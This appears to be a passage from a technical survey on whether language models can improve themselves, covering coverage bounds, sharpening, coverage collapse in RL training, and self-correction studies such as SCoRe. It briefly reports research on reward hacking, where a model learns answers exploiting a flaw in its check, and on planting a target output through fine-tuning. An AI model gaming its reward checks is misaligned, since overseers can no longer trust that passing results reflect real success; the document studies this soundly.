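A model that loses 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens has a KL divergence of 5. Guaranteeing a coverage profile of 10% or less with this inequality requires an $N$ of around $10^{22}$. But the main theorem shows that, for the model that best fits the training data, coverage improves with more data without this dependence on response length, and improves faster for larger $N$. In a graph-reasoning experiment, the KL divergence grew in proportion to response length while the coverage profile hardly changed. Within a single training run, the KL divergence kept falling even though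 coverage sometimes got worse.

These results assume that the pretraining data cover the task. If 10% of the relevant responses in the data are correct, a model that covers the data also covers the task, but it needs about ten times as many samples. If none are correct, the theorem does not guarantee that the model covers the task.

It also guarantees little about responses that are rare in the data. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and one makes up 1 in 1,000 of the data. A training set of 500 examples has a 61% chance of omitting it. If it does, the model that best fits the examples gives the rare response a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.1%, since the model fully covers the other response, which makes up 99.9% of the data. Pretraining has done well by this standard, even though an engineer could not elicit the rare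 response from the model.

### Why clever search does not remove the cost

Best-of-N is a crude method, and a cleverer one might find rare responses with far fewer samples. Foster and colleagues proved that in the worst case no method does. In their framework, a learner can obtain responses only by sampling from the base model or from reweighted versions of it, and they count the samples. The learner tries to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. The best policy for this goal is

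$$\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest ratio of $\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y \mid x)$ to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, the number of samples is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}.$$

The precise theorem has further constants, including a factor of ½ in the exponent, and requires responses with many independent features. The only other option is to request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text.

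The exponential term is a ceiling on the coverage coefficient, because the reward can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With a heavy penalty (a large $\beta$), the best policy stays close to the base model, so there is less improvement to find. For example, if the base model answers a prompt correctly once in 10,000 tries and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the best policy at $\beta = 0.2$ is right only 1.5% of the time and the coefficient is about 146. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy is almost always right and the coefficient is close to 10,000.

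The proof considers a single prompt with one hidden high-reward response. Each response has a vector of $d$ features, which the learner sees only after sampling that response. Reweighting the model raises the probability of responses whose features point in a chosen direction, but the hidden response becomes likely only if that direction is almost exactly right. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the right one, and finding a close match takes a number of guesses that grows exponentially with $d$. The alternative is to sample from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples.

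This hard case has only one prompt, so it does not rule out that a model would often produce the hidden response if given a revision prompt with a good critique.

Poor coverage means a learner must sample more responses, but it doesn't necessarily have to score more of them. Foster and colleagues point to an existing algorithm, XPO, that needs only on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, whatever the coverage, if the reward depends on $d$ features. In that case, scoring a moderate number of sufficiently different responses is enough to predict the reward of all the others. The learner can then recognise a good response, but it still has to generate one.

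Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, separates the number of reward requests from the number of samples. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs that differ in a way it has not yet seen. This would save a lot of work if a person had to grade each response. The number of samples still grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$, and the final policy also draws on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ base-model samples for each answer. When a unit test does the grading, requesting fewer rewards saves little, because sampling takes most of the compute.

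A learner can need far fewer attempts if it explores one step at a time. If a model gets each of 30 steps right half the time, the coefficient is 2 for each step but, as before, about a billion for the whole answer. A learner that could tell after each step whether the step was right would need about 60 single-step attempts in total.

Foster and colleagues proved a result of this kind, in which the coefficient for tokens replaces the one for whole responses. The learner must be able to return to any partial response and continue from there, which is easy with text, and to learn which partial responses are promising, which their theorem guarantees only under strong assumptions about the model's features. In the tree of the previous section, the learner cannot learn which partial responses are promising, because one path gives no information about any other. A critique that correctly locates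 the first wrong step may give a self-correction pipeline some of the same advantage, because the model can keep the steps before the error and resample the rest.

### Sharpening

A more basic objection to pipelines without an outside check is that training a model on its own outputs cannot create information that the model did not already contain. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies this. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the point but argue that the model may contain useful information that is hard to extract, and that self-improvement does the computation needed to extract it.

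Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a prompt begin with A and then divide evenly among ten endings, while 40% begin with B and all end the same way. If the model picks the most likely token at each step, it starts with A and produces a response whose probability is 6%, although the B response has a probability of 40%. Finding the most likely whole response is NP-hard in the worst case, whereas computing the probability of a given response is easy. The model can therefore be better at rating responses than at producing highly rated ones. Sharpening trains the model to produce the responses it rates highest. In most of the theory of sharpening, the rating is the response's log-probability under the base model.

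One sharpening method samples $N$ responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest rating and fine-tunes the model on it. This needs coverage, because the method can find the highest-rated possible response only if it is among the $N$ samples. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that the method is optimal in a worst-case sense when coverage is good, although a variant that adapts the number of samples to each prompt can beat this worst-case limit. They also analyse reinforcement learning with the rating as the reward, which can do without coverage if the learner explores deliberately.

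This doesn't contradict the sampling lower bound, because the two analyses count different things. Huang, Block and colleagues count prompts, samples and likelihood evaluations, and assume that the learner can solve its training problem exactly. Their exploration method builds on XPO, and Foster and colleagues point out that nobody knows a polynomial-time way to carry out XPO's optimisation, even for simple models. So exploration may save samples but require an optimisation with no known efficient algorithm.

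In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang, Block and colleagues found that choosing the response that the model rated highest out of 50 samples often beat picking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also improved performance. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, correct responses from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have higher probability than incorrect ones, which helps explain why the self-rating works.

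Sharpening by likelihood works only where correct responses are more probable than wrong ones. If a model assigns the correct response a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a wrong one a probability of 40%, sharpening makes the wrong response more common. Deliberate exploration does not help, because it only makes the highest-rated response easier to find. A separate judging step could do better than likelihood if the model can identify a correct response that it almost never produces.

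The data-processing objection does not apply to an outside check, because each result adds information. But the amount can be small. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, almost every result is a predictable failure, so 10,000 checks provide only about 15 bits in total.

### Losing good coverage during training

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but reinforcement learning samples from the model in training, so coverage can change from one step to the next. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that coverage can collapse under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind GRPO. REINFORCE repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that most increases the average reward.

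In their example there is a single prompt and the response coverage starts at 6 or less, so the best response has a probability of at least one sixth. Each response has its own parameter, and the learner uses exact gradients without sampling noise. The average reward rises throughout, but before the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, its response coverage grows to

$$e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})},$$

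where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. Asking for a quarter of the shortfall therefore doubles the exponent. With the best response so rare, the gradient almost vanishes and the number of training steps becomes exponential too. Sampling from the original base model would have found the best response quickly, since 17 samples have a 95% chance of containing a response with a probability of one sixth.

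A small calculation shows how the best response can lose ground. In REINFORCE with a separate parameter for each response, that parameter changes in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, a near-best response has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 2/3, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 1/6. The average reward is 0.8. The best response's parameter rises by $1/6 \times 0.2 = 0.033$, while the near-best response's parameter rises by $2/3 \times 0.15 = 0.1$, because it is four times as common. After one step of this size, the average reward has gone up from 0.80 to 0.83, but the best response has gone down from 16.7% to 16.3%. The theorem's example is constructed so that losses of this sort build up to an exponential one.

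Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that the collapse still happens even with a KL penalty that ties the model to the base model. A strong penalty would keep the model too close to the base model to reach a near-optimal reward, so the penalty has to be weak. A weak penalty pulls the model back only after coverage has become exponentially bad.

Their remedy is to reset the reference. In each round, the trainer makes the latest policy the new reference, applies a strong penalty for moving away from it, and improves the policy a little. If the learner solved every round exactly with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

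$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and its reward would be within $\beta \ln(C_{\text{base}})/t$ of the best possible, where $C_{\text{base}}$ is the response coverage of the base model. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends on its reward and not on how common it is, so the best response always gains. In the small example, one round with $\beta = 1$ would raise it from 16.7% to 19.3%.

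The guarantee is a little weaker when rounds are approximate. If each round is accurate enough, every policy in the sequence gives the best responses at least half as often as the base model did on most prompts (at least 82% of them for 1,000 rounds). Huang, Jiang and colleagues used this to prove that simplified versions of several popular training methods learn with a number of samples and steps polynomial in $C_{\text{base}}$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The full guarantees assume that training adjusts only a final layer over fixed features, and they treat each response as a single choice. The ProRL training recipe had already adopted resets because the penalty for leaving a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

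The collapse also depends on the kind of reward. With one prompt and a pass/fail check, the average reward equals the probability of a correct response, so coverage must improve whenever the average reward does. The collapse requires a reward that gives near misses almost full marks, as a dense reward or a model acting as judge might. With many prompts, however, the average pass rate can rise while the success rate on some hard prompts falls.

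Something like this appears to happen in practice. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR mainly reinforces responses that were already likely under the base model, whether or not they are correct. When the correct responses to a problem start out unlikely, training tends to make them even less likely. Resets may limit such losses, but they don't create coverage. The bounds in the guarantees grow with $C_{\text{base}}$, so they are large when correct responses are rare and vacuous when there are none.

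### Can training reach responses outside the support?

The most direct argument for a cap on self-improvement concerns a model's support, the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. The original version of the paper by Wu and colleagues includes a theorem that RLVR can never give positive probability to a correct response that had zero probability under the base model. The proof is by induction. The trained model starts as a copy of the base model, so at first the two have the same support. If a response has zero probability at some step, the trainer never samples it, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Wu and colleagues conclude that its probability is still zero after the update. It follows that, with unlimited samples, the trained model cannot solve any problem that the base model could not.

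A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so Wu and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to responses that are merely too rare to find, but the extension is weak. One step of their argument limits how much a response's probability can rise if the model stays within a given KL divergence of the base model. For a single prompt and a divergence of only 0.01 nats, their inequality would allow a rise from 0.01% to about 14%. An exact calculation lowers the limit to about 0.4%, which is still nearly 40 times the starting probability.

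The induction has a more serious gap. A response that the trainer never samples adds nothing to the gradient, but its probability can still change, because the model uses the same parameters for all responses and all prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) separates these effects. For a small training step on the average reward over $M$ prompts, the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes at the rate

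$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{x'} \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\Big[\, r(x',y')\,\big\langle \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),\, \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x') \big\rangle \Big].$$

The product in angle brackets is positive when making $y'$ more likely on prompt $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely on prompt $x$. If no sampled answer to $x$ earns a reward, the term for $x$ is zero. If every prompt had its own parameters, all the other terms would be zero too, and the model would learn nothing about $x$. This is the case in which the induction is sound. In a neural network the other terms are generally not zero, so a model that learns to carry digits in short sums may get better at long sums it has never solved.

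Such transfer can make a rare response much more likely. If training on other prompts raises the response's log-probability by 5 nats, its probability increases about 150-fold, for example from 1 in a million to about 1 in 6,700. The response may then start to appear in training samples, where it can be rewarded directly.

Transfer can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* studies reward hacking, in which a model learns answers that exploit a flaw in the check. In its base models, 13% of the weights that link one prompt to another were negative, so a reward on one prompt sometimes made the same kind of answer less likely on another. Experiments are needed to tell whether the net effect on a particular hard prompt is good or bad.

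A later version of the paper by Wu and colleagues gives a more favourable result for an idealised update. With a fixed reference and a pass/fail reward, the update multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, which is never below 1. The support stays the same, but a correct response that was too rare to find can become common, and pass@k cannot fall for any $k$. The original version claimed to prove that such updates always make the model's responses less varied, but the later version gives a counterexample in which the update raises a correct response's probability from 10% to 50% and the responses become more varied.

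Real gradient steps affect correct responses unequally. *Wrong the Same Way* shows that, when each prompt has its own parameters, the more common of two correct responses becomes even more likely relative to the other as long as the model still makes mistakes on that prompt. This could make rare correct solutions harder to find even as the success rate rises.

### Limits on information, computation and single algorithms

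The data-processing inequality and the two-world argument about a fixed log are both limits on information. No amount of computation can overcome them, but new feedback, such as the result of a unit test, can.

The sampling lower bound of Foster and colleagues is a limit on computation. It applies even with a perfect check, and it covers every algorithm that samples its responses from the base model or reweighted versions of it. The ways to reduce the computation are to find prompts that make the correct response more common, get useful feedback on partial answers, or supply a correct response from outside.

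Coverage collapse is a fault of particular training algorithms, since best-of-N and resetting the reference both avoid it on the same problem. The limit on sharpening by fine-tuning is also specific to the method, because adaptive sampling can beat it. The support-preservation theorem assumes that each response has its own parameter. Real language models are not built that way, so the theorem does not establish whether training a model on problems it can solve will enable it to solve the others.

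## Studies of models revising their own answers

Studies of revision can show whether critiques help a model reach correct answers that its first attempts don't. But many published gains have other explanations. A second attempt also lets the model guess again, follow a clearer prompt, or write its answer in a form the scoring software can read.

### What a fair test compares

One round of critique and rewriting takes three model calls, as many as it takes to generate three independent answers to the original question. If those three answers do as well, the critique has not helped.

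Suppose a model solves half of its problems 80% of the time and never solves the other half. Its first answers are right 40% of the time. If it answers every problem again from scratch, 8% of all problems go from wrong to right, because it gets 20% of the solvable half wrong at first and then gets 80% of those right. A revision method that fixes 8% of the problems therefore fixes no more than a retry would, and all the new successes may come from problems the model could already solve.

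A strict test would collect problems that the model fails in all of several hundred fresh samples, then let it revise its answers using the same amount of sampling. Most studies instead start from a single failed answer, so they provide a lot of evidence about how models revise but less about whether revision can produce correct answers that fresh sampling can't.

A fair test also counts wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes separately. A net gain of 2 points could come from fixing 3% of the problems and spoiling 1%, or from fixing 20% and spoiling 18%. Both counts matter unless the pipeline has a reliable verifier, which can discard the spoiled answers so that only the wrong-to-right changes matter.

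The two counts also help locate the failure. If a model spoils many right answers, it can't distinguish them from wrong ones. If it fixes few wrong answers, either it didn't detect the errors or it couldn't produce better answers. Presenting the same error differently, for example as someone else's, can help show which. If the model then fixes the error, it already had the ability, but the original framing didn't elicit it. If it fails under every framing, that is evidence, though not proof, that the fix lies outside the model's practical support.

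### From early gains to negative results

In 2023 several groups reported that models improved their answers considerably when prompted to criticise and rewrite them. Methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion relied on the plausible idea that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments and found that the gains depended on how the experiments were set up.

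Some revision loops used the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without it, two rounds of revision lowered the scores to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. Because of the key, the model retried only its wrong answers, which is a large advantage on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing at random among the untried options would have raised the score to about 88% after two retries.

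Other gains came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the revision prompt explained the task better than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Comparisons also often allowed the methods different numbers of responses. When both methods used nine responses on GSM8K, a debate among three copies of a model scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over independent answers scored 88.2%.

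Without the answer key, none of the four models scored higher on any benchmark after revising its answers. Llama-2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not recognise whether their own reasoning was correct.

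Training pipelines often have an answer key, so the results obtained with a key are the relevant ones for them. With a key, GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points on GSM8K, so it could propose some correct answers after failing. But nobody compared this gain with the gain from fresh retries on the same failed questions, so the critique may have contributed nothing.

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which identified feedback as the bottleneck, similarly found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables self-correction in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning, but few studies had compared it with strong alternatives.

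### Where repeated revision ends up

Revising many times doesn't remove the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model the process with two rates. Let $c$ be the probability that the model keeps a right answer right, and $f$ the probability that it fixes a wrong one. If $a_t$ is the accuracy after $t$ rounds, then

$$a_t = c\,a_{t-1} + f\,(1-a_{t-1}).$$

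Accuracy stops changing when $a_t = a_{t-1}$, which gives the limit

$$a_\infty = \frac{f}{1-c+f}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by $c-f$. The starting accuracy does not affect the limit. A model that keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 10% of its wrong ones ends up at 67% accuracy, so it improves if it starts at 50% and gets worse if it starts at 90%. Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured curves. Their revision prompt only asked the question again.

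With a perfect verifier, revision never changes a correct answer, so $c$ is 1. The share of errors left after $t$ rounds is then $(1-f)^t$. This is the formula for the chance that $t$ independent samples all fail, with the fix rate $f$ in place of the success rate $p$. If a round takes as much compute as a fresh sample, revision beats sampling on a given question only when $f$ is larger than $p$.

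The formula also predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%, but this requires the model to have some chance of fixing its answer to every question it gets wrong. Suppose a model fixes 20% of its errors per round on half of the failed questions and none on the other half. Applying the average fix rate of 10% to all of them predicts that ten rounds will remove 65% of the errors. Ten rounds actually remove 45%, and further rounds can never remove more than 50%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy converged to 100% with a perfect verifier. However, several of their datasets are multiple-choice or yes/no tests, where repeated guessing eventually finds the right option. The result may not carry over to a task with millions of possible wrong answers.

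### Errors that models miss only in their own work

The fix rate combines noticing an error with proposing something better. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A model that corrects the user's error evidently has the knowledge to correct its own. Tsui defines the blind spot as

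$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

Across 14 open models not specially trained in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that for every 100 errors a typical model corrected in a user's message, it corrected only about 36 in its own reply. Some of the errors were trivial, such as a sum that was off by one.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word gives no information about what is wrong, so the models could already correct the error but had failed to recognise it. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In common instruction datasets, the typical example contains no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on", whereas datasets written by reasoning models contain many. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, had little or no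 blind spot.

But most of the errors in this benchmark were not the tested model's own. A model's natural mistakes may come from a lack of ability, which another framing doesn't fix. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have lacked the ability to catch the rest, or needed yet another framing. A self-correction pipeline works on a model's natural mistakes, so the share it catches should be closer to this figure.

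In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. The claim either appeared only there or was also repeated word for word as a user's message, a tool's output, or an entry in a memory file. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the claim when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but flagged it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry. Repeating the claim in these ways significantly increased flagging in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

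Each combination had only 30 items, and repeating a claim draws attention to it whatever its label. In a control experiment with one model, setting the claim apart and changing its label both contributed to the effect. More importantly for training, relabelling did not make final answers more accurate, because the models had often worked out the right value without mentioning the error. Getting models to explicitly recognise the error would therefore give a pipeline better critiques but few additional correct answers.

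### When someone points out the error

If models fail to fix their errors only because they don't recognise them, they should be able to fix them once told. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted 2,000 errors in good answers and asked two models to improve the answers with and without simulated user feedback. They also used 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained.

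| Share of errors fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |

On the planted errors, feedback removed more than half of Qwen3-8B's failures, which suggests that recognising errors was the larger problem. But some of the feedback stated the solution, so it also helped the model propose fixes. For most of the 22% of errors that remained despite feedback, the model failed to produce a fix. The results on real conversations are less certain because the automatic grader agreed only weakly with human annotators on them.

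In the same experiments, a stronger model judged the answers revised with and without feedback. For errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only with feedback, the judge rated the fixed answer better 54.6% of the time when the errors were planted and 34% of the time in real conversations. In the other cases, it rated the unfixed answer better or rated the two equal. A pipeline that uses such a judge to select revisions may therefore discard many of the fixes that the model could not have made alone.

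Small models can fail to correct their mistakes even after being given the right answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of reasoning problems. After a wrong answer, the model received the correct one and had to write itself a hint that did not reveal it. When the model tried the question again with the hint, accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average.

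This gain probably overstates how much the hints helped. The models retried only questions they had failed, so they could not lose any right answers, and some retries would have succeeded without a hint. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, since they often repeated themselves or drifted away from the problem. The models failed at proposing correct answers, either because they could not turn a known answer into useful guidance or because they could not follow that guidance. Still, one hint per question is too few to show that a model has no chance of producing the right answer, and limits of 256 to 2,048 tokens may have cut some reasoning short.

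### Easy checks and unreadable answers

Revision works much better when the model can easily check an answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on tasks that included SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and made right answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. Because checking is relatively easy here, the main obstacle on the third of the problems that Mistral Large failed both times may be finding a correct solution.

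Results were mixed on questions that are harder to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% to 13.5% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It corrected wrong answers on 11% of all questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, so it kept fewer than a quarter of its right answers. It got about 12% of the questions it had first answered wrongly right on revision. This is not far from guessing afresh on every question, and the main failure is again in recognising which answers are right.

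The models in this study always chose the most likely next token, and the researchers did not measure how often a few varied samples would have solved the same problems. The SAT results therefore show that models can check and repair answers without help, but not that ordinary sampling could not have produced the repaired answers.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found larger gains across a range of models and correction methods. In the most striking case, the Self-Refine method raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions usually have four options, so the starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that some first answers failed for reasons other than bad reasoning.

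One such reason is that scoring software has to find the answer in the model's text. If a response runs out of space before stating its answer, the software marks it wrong, and a revision that merely states the answer looks like a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}.$$

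The first part comes from answers that are readable before and after revision, the second from answers that become readable, and the third, which is zero or negative, from answers that become unreadable.

Qwen3.5-9B seemed to gain 14.5 points from revision on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but only 0.8 points came from changes between readable answers. When the researchers kept the model's reasoning from before and after revision but forced it to state a readable answer each time, the gain fell to 5.3 points. Where unreadable answers were common, forcing readable ones typically removed about 70% of the difference between the apparent gain and the gain from changes between readable answers. Some of the remaining difference could be genuine correction.

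Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters almost never changed a readable answer, except on trivia questions, where revision raised scores by 1 to 5 points. They either missed their errors or did not act on them, so the experiment does not show what corrections they could have proposed. Models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed their answers more often, usually for the worse, which indicates that they were poor at recognising errors.

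### SCoRe and training a model to revise

Because prompting so often fails, researchers have tried to train models to correct themselves. The best-known attempt is SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method from Google DeepMind described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). SCoRe trains a model on its own attempts and uses an answer checker only during training.

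The first experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fixed sets of corrections generated by the base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. One version, STaR, trained on the cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another paired wrong answers with separately sampled right ones. The table gives the results on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with changes as a share of all problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
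|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions (STaR) | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, plus right answers followed by right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Supervised training failed in two ways. First, the model got better at correcting the base model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own, which had changed during training. In the terms used earlier, the data lacked situation coverage. Kumar told VentureBeat that such a model might be able to fix the base model's mistakes but not detect its own. Second, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, a failure called behaviour collapse. When the training data also included right answers left unchanged, the model no longer corrected wrong answers or made right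 ones wrong.

Fresh samples from the model in training solve the first problem but not the second. A model can earn the same reward on the training problems by answering correctly straight away as by correcting itself, and ordinary reinforcement learning drifted towards answers that never changed. SCoRe discourages this in two stages:

1. The trainer rewards only the second answer and applies a strong penalty if first answers drift from those of the base model. The model therefore has to learn to improve on mistakes like its original ones.
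2. The trainer rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the second reward minus the first. Fixing a wrong answer earns extra reward, and spoiling a right one incurs a heavy penalty.

Both stages helped. On MATH, revision added 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. The base model lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, while the model trained with SCoRe gained 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The trained model also fixed a larger share of its wrong first answers, 14.5% compared with about 10%, partly because it had fewer of them. But on MATH it mainly learned when to leave an answer alone, which is an improvement in recognition.

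In programming, by contrast, most of the improvement came from additional fixes. On the HumanEval benchmark, Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected a wrong first answer on 7.9% of all problems before training and 15.2% after it, while the share of problems where it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. Accuracy on the second attempt rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, although first attempts became slightly worse.

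SCoRe also did well when revision and fresh sampling had the same budget of 32 answers per problem. A majority vote over 32 fresh answers gained 7.4 points, while 16 fresh answers followed by one revision of each gained 10.5. This is better evidence for revision than most earlier studies provide. However, the extra gain could come from correct answers that were already present in the fresh samples but too rare to win a majority vote.

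Later work suggests that supervised training can help when the examples come from a stronger source. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. Nearly all the examples were about subjects other than mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of checking. This is compatible with the failures that Kumar and colleagues found, because Tsui's examples came from other models and the test used inserted errors, which the model often had the knowledge to fix.

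More recent reasoning models correct themselves while producing the first answer, restarting when they detect an error in their approach. Prompting them to revise further often improves their answers little. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on the output of a reasoning model, scored about the same after revision on most tasks. For such models, comparing first and second answers misses most of the revision, because it happens before the first answer is complete.

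## Training experiments that start from zero or near-zero success

Most revision studies test a model without training it on the revised answers. Training might still succeed where revision fails, because each update changes the model and can make a correct answer more likely in the next round of samples. Several groups have tried this on tasks that a model rarely or never solves at the start, without giving it worked solutions. The models learned nothing when they trained only on unsolved problems with a pass/fail reward. Easier problems or partial scores sometimes helped them start learning, but in almost every case the researchers had to supply some information of their own.

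### Planting and suppressing a behaviour

Clay and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward to train four Qwen models on their film-quotation task, where the target is a line about life being like a box of chocolates. They trained three versions of each model: the released model, one fine-tuned to plant the line using a mix in which it made up 20% of the examples, and one fine-tuned to suppress it. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the line before and after reinforcement learning.

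| Model | Line planted | As released | Line suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The clearest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-8B. The released version never produced the line, before or after training, while the version with the line planted reached 100% after training. The model could evidently learn to produce the line reliably, but it needed some successes to start from. Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence because the released models that started at 3.52% and 0.48% also differ in size and pretraining. A count of zero in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%.

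Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps before it began to improve. If a trainer samples eight answers at a time, 25% of the groups of eight contain at least one success when the starting success rate is 3.52%. The share is 4% at a starting rate of 0.48% and 2.5% at 0.31%.

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment on one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left-hand side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so the solutions lie on two lines, one with 67 points and the other with 51. Both lines pass through the origin, so the correct answer is $67 + 51 - 1 = 117$. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this answer in 3.92% of 128 attempts before training and in 10.2% after training with a pass/fail reward. A version with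 the answer planted rose from 26.6% to 85.9%.

Clay and colleagues attribute the small gain from 3.92% to the rarity of successes. But Qwen2-7B started with a slightly lower success rate on the film quotation and reached 99.9%, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The length of the run and the variety of reasoning behind the correct answers may also matter.

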